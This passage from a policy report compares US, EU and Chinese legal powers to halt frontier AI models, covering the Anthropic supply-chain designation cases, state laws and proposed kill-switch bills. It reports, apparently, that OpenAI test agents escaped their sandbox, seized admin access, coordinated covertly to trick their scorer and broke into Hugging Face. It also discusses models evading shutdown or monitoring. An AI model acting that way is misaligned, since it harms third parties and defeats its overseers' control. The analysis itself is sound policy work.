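| Through the developer's chatbot app | Covered | Covered only if users can see each other's content or ByteDance runs the app |
| Through a programming interface on the developer's servers | Covered | Probably not covered |
| As open weights on an American company's servers | Arguably covered | Probably not covered |
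| As open weights on their own computers | Arguably covered, but hard to enforce | Not covered |

Commerce would have a straightforward case against a chatbot or interface that sends Americans' prompts to China, but a weaker one against open weights. The rules apply to technology that a Chinese company designed or developed, so a model isn't automatically exempt when an American company hosts it. But the executive order also requires a foreign interest in the property. Developers usually keep the copyright when they publish weights under an open licence, and that might count as such an interest.

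Challengers to the ban would also cite the Berman Amendment's protection for informational materials, so Commerce would have to persuade a judge that model weights are more like working software than information.

The government would also need a different account of the risk. A model hosted on a US server need not send any data to China, so officials would have to argue that it might contain hidden flaws, such as a tendency to write insecure code in certain situations. Such flaws are possible, but harder to prove than a flow of data to China.

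### DeepSeek on government devices

Governments have much more freedom over the software they use themselves. In January 2025 the US Navy and NASA told their staff not to use DeepSeek. In February New York and Virginia followed Texas in banning it from state devices. An employer can decide what runs on its own computers, so officials didn't have to prove a breach of any law or give the company a hearing. Privacy regulators abroad restricted the service for the public.

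A ban on an app may not cover the same model inside another company's product. Congress addressed this gap in the defence authorisation act that Trump signed in December 2025. The act requires the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and restricts contractors' use of it in defence work. Because the restriction depends on the developer, it should also apply to DeepSeek's weights hosted on an American server.

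In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's civilian purchasing, proposed a broader measure, a contract clause for AI systems that restricted components developed or controlled by foreign entities. An American chatbot built on a Chinese open-weight model would contain such a component. GSA narrowed the restrictions in June after criticism from industry, according to The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). The final clause covers new solicitations from 19 October. It applies only if a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A contractor that uses a Chinese model for its own payroll would therefore probably be unaffected.

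None of these measures stops private businesses from using Chinese model weights. A bill Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, which could make downloading those weights illegal.

### Two designations of Anthropic

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) lets agencies exclude a supplier from their contracts and subcontracts to reduce supply-chain risk. Congress was thinking mainly of hostile foreign suppliers, but in March 2026 the Pentagon used the Act against Anthropic.

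Anthropic had refused to drop its contractual limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 4 March the company received two designation letters citing different statutes.

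| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA, 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Latest known position | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending on 20 November |

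Several agencies cut off Claude within hours or days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic predicted that it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. A preliminary injunction on 26 March prevented a full test of these forecasts.

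Hegseth's boycott could have done far more damage than the designations. Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the Pentagon and host Claude. If they had followed his post literally, they would have had to stop hosting Claude for anyone, and the government's power as a customer would have worked much like a ban on the whole market.

### Why the courts disagreed

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that no statute authorised the boycott. She held that section 3252 is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a system, and that Anthropic was not such an adversary. The Pentagon had first suggested that the company could shut Claude off during an operation, but undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Officials also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

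That left their distrust of the company. Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also noted that Hegseth's earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act had implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, and that a senior official had emailed the company the day after the designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal.

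The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation, weighing what it called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September it upheld the designation. FASCSA covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, and the majority decided that this doesn't require bad intent. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trains Claude and can supply new versions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges also relied on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA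 did require malice.

The different wording of the statutes can explain why the courts disagreed about intent, but not why they disagreed about retaliation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks. Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms clearly mattered, but the majority's conclusion is hard to accept because the Pentagon, in its memo justifying the designation, complained that the company was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

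The Pentagon's supporters argue that it needs to know an essential supplier won't restrict lawful military uses. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, says Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. The uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from using Claude in their defence work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company that refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection would now also be a supply-chain risk.

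### The position now

The Pentagon set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all its Anthropic-related activities, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by mid-September the Pentagon was close to moving its classified work to other models.

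Lawyers give contractors slightly different advice. Mondaq says they don't have to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* recommends treating the order as an active requirement. The order concerns work under Pentagon contracts, so a contractor can generally still use Claude for unrelated commercial customers.

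Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

The dispute suggests that the government can use its buying power to hurt a domestic developer without keeping its model from the public. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, the day after Trump's order, according to MeriTalk. Anthropic also launched Fable 5 to the public in June while the FASCSA designation was in force. The government was using its power to remove limits on a model's use, whereas a safety regulator would normally want to add them.

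The D.C. Circuit's reading of FASCSA could still be useful for safety. If an agency can exclude a model because of how its training might affect its behaviour, it could presumably exclude an AI agent that had broken out of its test environment, even if the developer meant no harm. But the exclusion would protect only the agency's own systems and contracts.

### Dangerous American models and harmless Chinese ones

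Under its foreign-adversary rules, the Commerce Department considers risk only after establishing a link to a foreign adversary. If an American and a Chinese company each offered a chatbot that could write the same attack code, Commerce could use these rules to ban the Chinese chatbot but not the American one. It could also open a case against a Chinese translation model with no dangerous abilities if it thought the supplier posed a security risk.

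Open weights make that link harder to establish. An American start-up might download a Chinese model, train it further on its own data, and sell the result under a new name from servers in Virginia. Its customers' prompts would stay in the United States, and its app would not be under foreign control. Commerce would have to argue that a Chinese company had still developed the product, and its rules don't define how much further training makes a Chinese model American.

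## US state frontier laws and the blocking powers proposed in Congress

Unlike the Commerce Department's foreign-adversary rules, which can't stop an American model, state laws can apply without a foreign connection. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, which mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents. Several proposals in Congress would go further by letting federal officials or a judge halt a model, but none had become law by early December 2026.

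### What the states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

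California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A company commits a violation if it breaks its own framework. For example, California can fine a company that promises not to release a model until outside testers approve its safeguards, then releases it without their approval. A company that never made that promise would not break this rule by releasing the model.

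New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 passed in May 2026, during the fight over federal preemption described in Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. According to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, while Connecticut has a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

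Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act lets state officials stop a release. Illinois's auditors may find that a company ignored its own safety plan, but that finding doesn't require the company to take its model offline.

### The release ban New York gave up

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stronger. It forbade large developers to release a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would still not have needed permission to launch a model, but the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce a clear prohibition.

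In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with SB 53's language, as Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline* reported. She and the legislature agreed on a version based mainly on the Californian law, with a shorter reporting deadline and without the release ban.

One weakness of the ban was that a developer couldn't know before launch whether a judge would later find the risk unreasonable, but companies already face that uncertainty under ordinary negligence law. Without the ban, a New York developer that publishes an honest framework, follows it and reports its incidents can release a very dangerous model without breaking the RAISE Act.

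### Injunctions under older laws

State attorneys general also enforce laws that are not specific to AI. California's unfair competition law lets the state's attorney general ask a judge to stop any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. New York's attorney general can ask a judge to stop repeated or persistent fraud or illegality.

The strongest lawsuit would be against a company that had lied about its safety tests or ignored its published framework. A judge could order the company to stop making false claims, and might halt sales until it had done the tests. The company would reply that the legislature had already chosen a fine as the remedy for breaking a framework. A company that had been open about the danger would be harder to sue because it had misled nobody.

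Public nuisance law fits the danger better because it protects people who never bought the product. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in older homes because they or their predecessors had promoted it while knowing it was dangerous. But in 2004 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected Chicago's nuisance case against gun makers and dealers, partly because criminals had caused the harm.

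A model that writes attack code for criminals is more like the guns than the paint. The state would have a better case against an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers by itself, because the product would cause the harm without a criminal using it. Either way, the attorney general would have to convince a judge that serious harm was likely, and the company would raise the First Amendment. An injunction is possible, but a state could not count on getting one within days based on a worrying test result.

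### Federal attempts to override the states

President Trump cannot repeal a state law by executive order. His December 2025 order instead indicated that the federal government would challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a national framework, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The White House also lobbies state legislatures. Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill* reports that it told Utah it was "categorically opposed" to a fairly mild, Republican-sponsored transparency bill.

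Congress could override the states, but the main House proposals would leave injunctions available. A draft package from June 2026 would have imposed a three-year suspension of state laws on how developers build models. It would have kept general consumer protection statutes (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would also preserve general laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the Act's targets. States would lose their own frontier laws, but their attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' reports and enforce federal fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, a larger penalty than those laws allow.

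Trahan has since revised her position on the override. In a new summary published on 19 November, it would displace weaker state laws but keep stronger ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without him.

### Six proposals for stopping a model

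| Proposal | Who could act | Trigger | Role of the courts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident outside testing | Review after the order | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Review after the order | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and criminal penalties if wilful |
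| SAFE AI Act, outline | Federal government | "Serious and immediate danger" | Sponsors promise due process | Civil penalties |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Federal government | A model judged unsafe | Company can challenge the block | Not reported |
| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, through a judge | Near-term risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Judge decides first | Not reported |
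| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of AI | No approval, or a dangerous system | Not reported | Up to 20 years in prison |

Three House members announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), but the act has no bill text yet. Senator Mark Warner uses the same name for a different plan, on testing models through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

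The Senate draft comes from Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. In September the negotiators still disagreed about how much power to give the government and who should run the safety tests.

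### The Kill Switch Act's trigger

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill's sponsors also cited the June order against Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model running, cut off users and shut the system down. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency CISA, order them to take these steps. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as covering an "imminent" event. The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order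 only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred".

The Secretary could act if a system had interfered with a lawful shutdown instruction, hidden a capability or action from monitoring, escaped control, or caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through behavior its developer didn't intend. The first three cases don't require death or damage, so she could act on an early sign that a model was resisting control. But she could not act merely because researchers had found a way round a model's safeguards, which is what led to the June order against Anthropic.

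The bill may also not cover the attack that prompted it. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the OpenAI agents were in a test. Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents got out, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" has no such limit. The bill's duties apply to companies that offer a system to third parties, so the pre-release model involved might fall outside the bill anyway.

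The bill's wording might exclude new models. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this leaves out a system launched this year, because that system earned nothing last year. Homeland Security would probably read "such technology" to mean all of a company's advanced systems, and it could update the definitions by rule. A company that only publishes weights and offers no hosted service might also fall outside the bill.

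A company must obey an order while appealing it. It has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the request counts as refused if the department doesn't answer within five days. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order for a month could cost the company $600 million.

### Acting before the harm

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use without waiting for an incident. The model would have to pose an imminent risk of causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. That incident would have to involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out an attack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

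Companies would have protections that Anthropic did not have in June. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding, last 90 days, and be renewable only with a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and what the company must do to have it lifted. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, and the company could then go to the federal district court in Washington.

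The Act would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still be able to issue an order like the June one, because that order also rested on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Preventing them from lowering it is a mistake if developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power. In ten years, a model well below the threshold could be more dangerous than any model above it today. The bill handles open weights better, since it treats publishing a model's weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment.

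Anthropic's draft has almost the same danger threshold but would require a judge's approval before the government could suspend a model. It would bar all other agencies from suspending one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. The model would keep running while the government assembled its evidence for the judge, though the judge's review need not take long, since judges can act quickly when lives are at stake.

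Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an outline he published on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that the outline includes independent testing, with government authority to block unsafe models, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop its successor.

### Permission before release

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses people in most fields or could disempower humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop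 these models and approval to deploy them. The department could order dangerous systems to be disabled or disconnected from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Representative Pramila Jayapal proposes federal charters for AI companies, similar to those for national banks. Under her framework, Congress would have to approve a charter for any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company", and she has not introduced it as a bill.

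### Is a kill switch a security weakness?

In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, supporters of the Kill Switch Act argue that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their own systems. They also want officials to have a clear process for ordering a shutdown.

The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The article argues that a required shutdown mechanism gives attackers a target, and that banks and power grids will soon depend on the AI systems it can shut down. It adds that foreign governments might avoid American AI that Washington could turn off.

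The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weak for hosted models. The chip gave the government its own access, whereas under this bill the company would keep the controls and carry out the order. Providers of hosted models already have such controls, as Anthropic showed in June. The objection is more serious for AI agents that run inside a customer's own systems, where a remote off switch might give attackers a new way to break in. Under the bill, officials would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require companies to be able to move essential work to a backup.

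DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that advanced models might learn to bypass the switch. This risk is a reason to test the switch regularly, which the bill does not expressly require.

The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the danger of political abuse harder to dismiss. Under the Kill Switch Act, a single department would decide both whether an incident had happened and how to respond, and its orders would have no expiry date. "Loss of control" includes any case where a system pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, so an unfriendly official could apply the term to many ordinary malfunctions. The order must be proportionate and Congress must receive a report, but the company would be offline while it contested the order. The FRONTIER Act's time limits and burden of proof would make such abuse harder without stopping officials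 from acting in an emergency.

### Prospects in Congress

The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends, and Obernolte had hoped for a December vote on a combined package. In mid-September, the Senate had no timetable for votes on several AI bills, including a kill switch bill from Republican John Kennedy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

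From January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes to get through the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks kill switches and mandatory incident reports might attract majorities that large, but that it would be hard to win them for a stronger bill at today's level of concern.

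## Gaps between the powers, tested on five cases

The table shows how the powers in force in December 2026 apply to five cases in China, the EU and the United States. "Domestic" means the developer is based in the place whose officials want to act. The times are estimates unless a rule sets them.

| Case | Where | Power available | Time to act | Proof needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted domestic model, found dangerous after launch | China | Suspension of the service | Days | A serious or uncorrected violation of the rules | The service stops |
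| | EU | Interim order | Days or weeks, untested | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | The model leaves the EU market if the provider obeys |
| | US | "Is informed" letter | Hours | A security risk from foreign access | Foreigners lose access, and perhaps everyone does |
| Hosted foreign model | China | Network block | Hours or days | A breach, such as a missing filing | Mainland users lose access |
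| | EU | Interim order, or a privacy order in one country | Days or weeks | As above, or a breach of privacy law | EU users lose access if the provider obeys |
| | US | Foreign-adversary rules | Normally up to 180 days | A link to a foreign adversary and an undue risk | The model leaves the US market |
| Planned publication of weights | China | None in force | – | – | The developer can publish |
| | EU | Interim order before the upload | Days or weeks, untested | Urgent risk and an apparent breach | No upload if the provider obeys |
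| | US | None unless BIS changes its rule on published technology | Perhaps days | Reasons that survive a free speech challenge | Publication would need a licence |
| Model used only inside its developer | China | None under the generative AI rules | – | – | Internal use continues |
| | EU | Perhaps a demand for information | Weeks | A link to a model on the EU market | Officials get documents |
| | US | Letter covering foreign staff | Hours | A security risk from foreign access | American staff can carry on |
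| Developer can't show the model is safe | China | Refusal to complete the filing | Before launch | None, because the provider must satisfy the regulator | No public service |
| | EU | Request for safeguards or withdrawal | Weeks or months | A breach, or serious concern after an evaluation | Safeguards or withdrawal, backed by fines |
| | US | Voluntary review | Up to 30 days | None | A delay if the developer agrees |

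### Hosted models

American officials can act fastest against a domestic hosted model, but only if foreigners use it or work on it. Chinese regulators and the Commission don't need a foreign user, but they generally have to identify a breach.

Officials also have to decide how dangerous a model must be before they act. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two approaches. Officials can ask whether the model adds much to what an adversary could already do with other tools, or they can act on any sensitive capability, however common it is. Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5 would matter a lot under the first approach and hardly at all under the second.

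The first approach is fairer to developers, but officials would need to know what every rival model can do. Hoefer expects agencies to favor the second because it is easier to administer. He also notes that no published standard links CAISI's test results to particular restrictions.

If the hosted model is foreign, the United States would be the slowest of the three to act. Its foreign-adversary rules cover a Chinese developer but not a French one, and its export controls don't cover imports. For a dangerous French model, the President could declare an emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, since the model would clearly be foreign property. The company would argue that the model's answers are informational materials, which the Act protects.

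The Commission has the same powers over foreign providers as over European ones. "A US address does not put a lab outside the EU regulator's reach," Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin told The Next Web. But the Commission had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. According to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, the Commission unit that holds the new enforcement powers had only 36 people when those powers took effect.

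### The attack on Hugging Face

In the fourth case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block hacking and confined the agents to closed environments. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents behind most of the attack ran on a research model the company never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, was also involved.

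OpenAI had warnings. Its agents could install software through an internal service called Artifactory, and in May they began using it to leave notes for one another. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff, who traced the activity to agents in a cyber test. The staff on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory and took the service offline, but resumed cyber tests two days later.

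On 8 July agents set up a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. Many had impossible tasks, so they worked together on ways to trick the program that scored them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

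Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face, and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Many of the agents' runs had also ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI noticed nothing until 19 July, when it got an alert about agents attacking its own systems. The next day it linked those agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and stopped the test. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model.

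METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine how the company had responded. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The account of what OpenAI knew and when therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, although it includes the company's mistakes.

### Could anyone have ordered a halt?

No authority ordered OpenAI to stop, and probably none could have done so during the attack. A Commerce Department letter could have kept foreign staff away from the research model, but American staff could have continued the test.

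The break-in offered a better legal basis. Hugging Face had already reported it to law enforcement when it disclosed it publicly on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally break into a computer, and lets victims seek an injunction. OpenAI had a good defence because it hadn't intended the break-in, but that defence would have been much weaker if the company had kept running the test after learning what its agents had done.

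California officials may not have been entitled to a report. Three of SB 53's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

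KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering only tests designed to bring out that deception. Their reading fits the text better, and under it the exclusion would not cover OpenAI's test, which was of hacking skills. OpenAI might still have had no duty to report, because that duty also requires catastrophic risk.

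The European Commission's enforcement powers began 13 days after OpenAI stopped the test. OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, but it isn't clear that it had to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* points out that the Act defines a serious incident with AI systems in mind and seems to count damage to property only if it is physical. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts.

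The Act's exemption for testing before release is another obstacle. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement brings the incident under the Act, and that OpenAI then had to include the research model in its report. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports a Commission official's view that the Act can apply when a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market.

Even if both are right, the Commission could get information more easily than it could force a halt. It can order a provider to keep a model off the market, but this model was never going to be put on the market. If the Commission evaluated Sol and found a serious systemic risk, it could request safeguards such as better isolation during tests. Those safeguards might prevent the next attack, but the process would be far too slow to stop one in progress.

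China's generative AI rules wouldn't cover a similar test at a Chinese laboratory. The police could investigate the break-in under the Cybersecurity Law, which forbids intrusions into other people's networks, but they too would first have to find out who was responsible.

An official with full power to stop the test would still have needed to know about it. The best moment to act was 27 June, when OpenAI's staff had the alert and misjudged it. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in November that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. In another case, outside researchers discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident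 report on the hijacked German wiki*.

An order would also have had to cover more than the model behind the Hugging Face attack, or it would have left other agents running. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model found signing keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

### Weights after a takedown

Past withdrawals show how little an order would achieve once weights are online.

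In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which lets people download a file from one another without a central server. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but copies kept circulating.

In April 2024 a Microsoft team published the model WizardLM-2, then withdrew it within about a day because the team had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Users had already copied the model and uploaded it again. Microsoft's licence allowed this, so the company could not use copyright to remove the copies. In August 2024 Runway deleted its image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and other users put a copy back on the same site.

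People also build new models from published weights. In March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 training a version of LLaMA to follow instructions. An order that names only the original model might not cover such a version, and the regulator may struggle to prove where it came from.

The largest models are harder for people to run themselves. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte even when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 13 of them just to hold the weights. Most people would therefore use a copy run by a hosting company, which officials can find.

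In the EU, the Digital Services Act sets out how authorities can order a site such as Hugging Face to remove illegal content. The Act does not make a dangerous model illegal, so an authority must base its order on another law. Privacy regulators can act against a company that runs a copy of the model containing personal data. The Commission can put pressure on app stores and search engines over apps built on the model's weights, as it did over undressing apps in December.

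Chinese regulators can suspend any public service that runs a copy of a model with published weights without a filing. American officials have fewer options because their export rules don't cover published weights. They could try their foreign-adversary rules if the model is Chinese.

None of these measures affects someone who already has a small model on a home computer, unless possessing it is a crime.

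### A developer that can't show its model is safe

In the fifth case, nobody has been hurt and no test has found a specific danger, but the developer's evidence of safety is poor. This could become common if models learn to recognise tests and behave better during them. Who can stop the model depends on whether the developer must prove that it is safe or the authority must prove that it is dangerous.

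In China the provider of a public service has that burden, while in the United States officials can only ask the developer to wait. The EU is in between. A developer with no credible risk assessment is probably in breach of the AI Act, so the Commission could fine it or request the model's withdrawal. But weak evidence of safety doesn't by itself prove the urgent risk of serious damage that an interim order requires.

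EU legislators have gone further with the December ban on intimate-image tools. It also covers systems without adequate safeguards, so a model can be unlawful before anyone has misused it. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), compliance for general-purpose image tools depends in practice on whether the safeguards are adequate and the provider can show it.

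A similar rule for attack code would cover the fifth case much better than present law does. It would be harder to write, because security teams use the same code to test their own systems, whereas an intimate image made without consent has no such legitimate use.

### Britain, South Korea and Japan

**Britain** has no statute on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement and can't issue orders. Other authorities have powers over parts of the problem. Ofcom can ask a court to block some online services, and the Information Commissioner can order a company to stop using personal data. In October 2023 the Commissioner gave preliminary notice of such an order over Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, but dropped the case in May 2024 after the company produced a better risk assessment.

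Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, ministers can block deals, including licences, that give someone control of sensitive technology, or attach conditions to them. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing image-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could use the same power against a sale or exclusive licence of model weights, but not against a developer that launches its own model.

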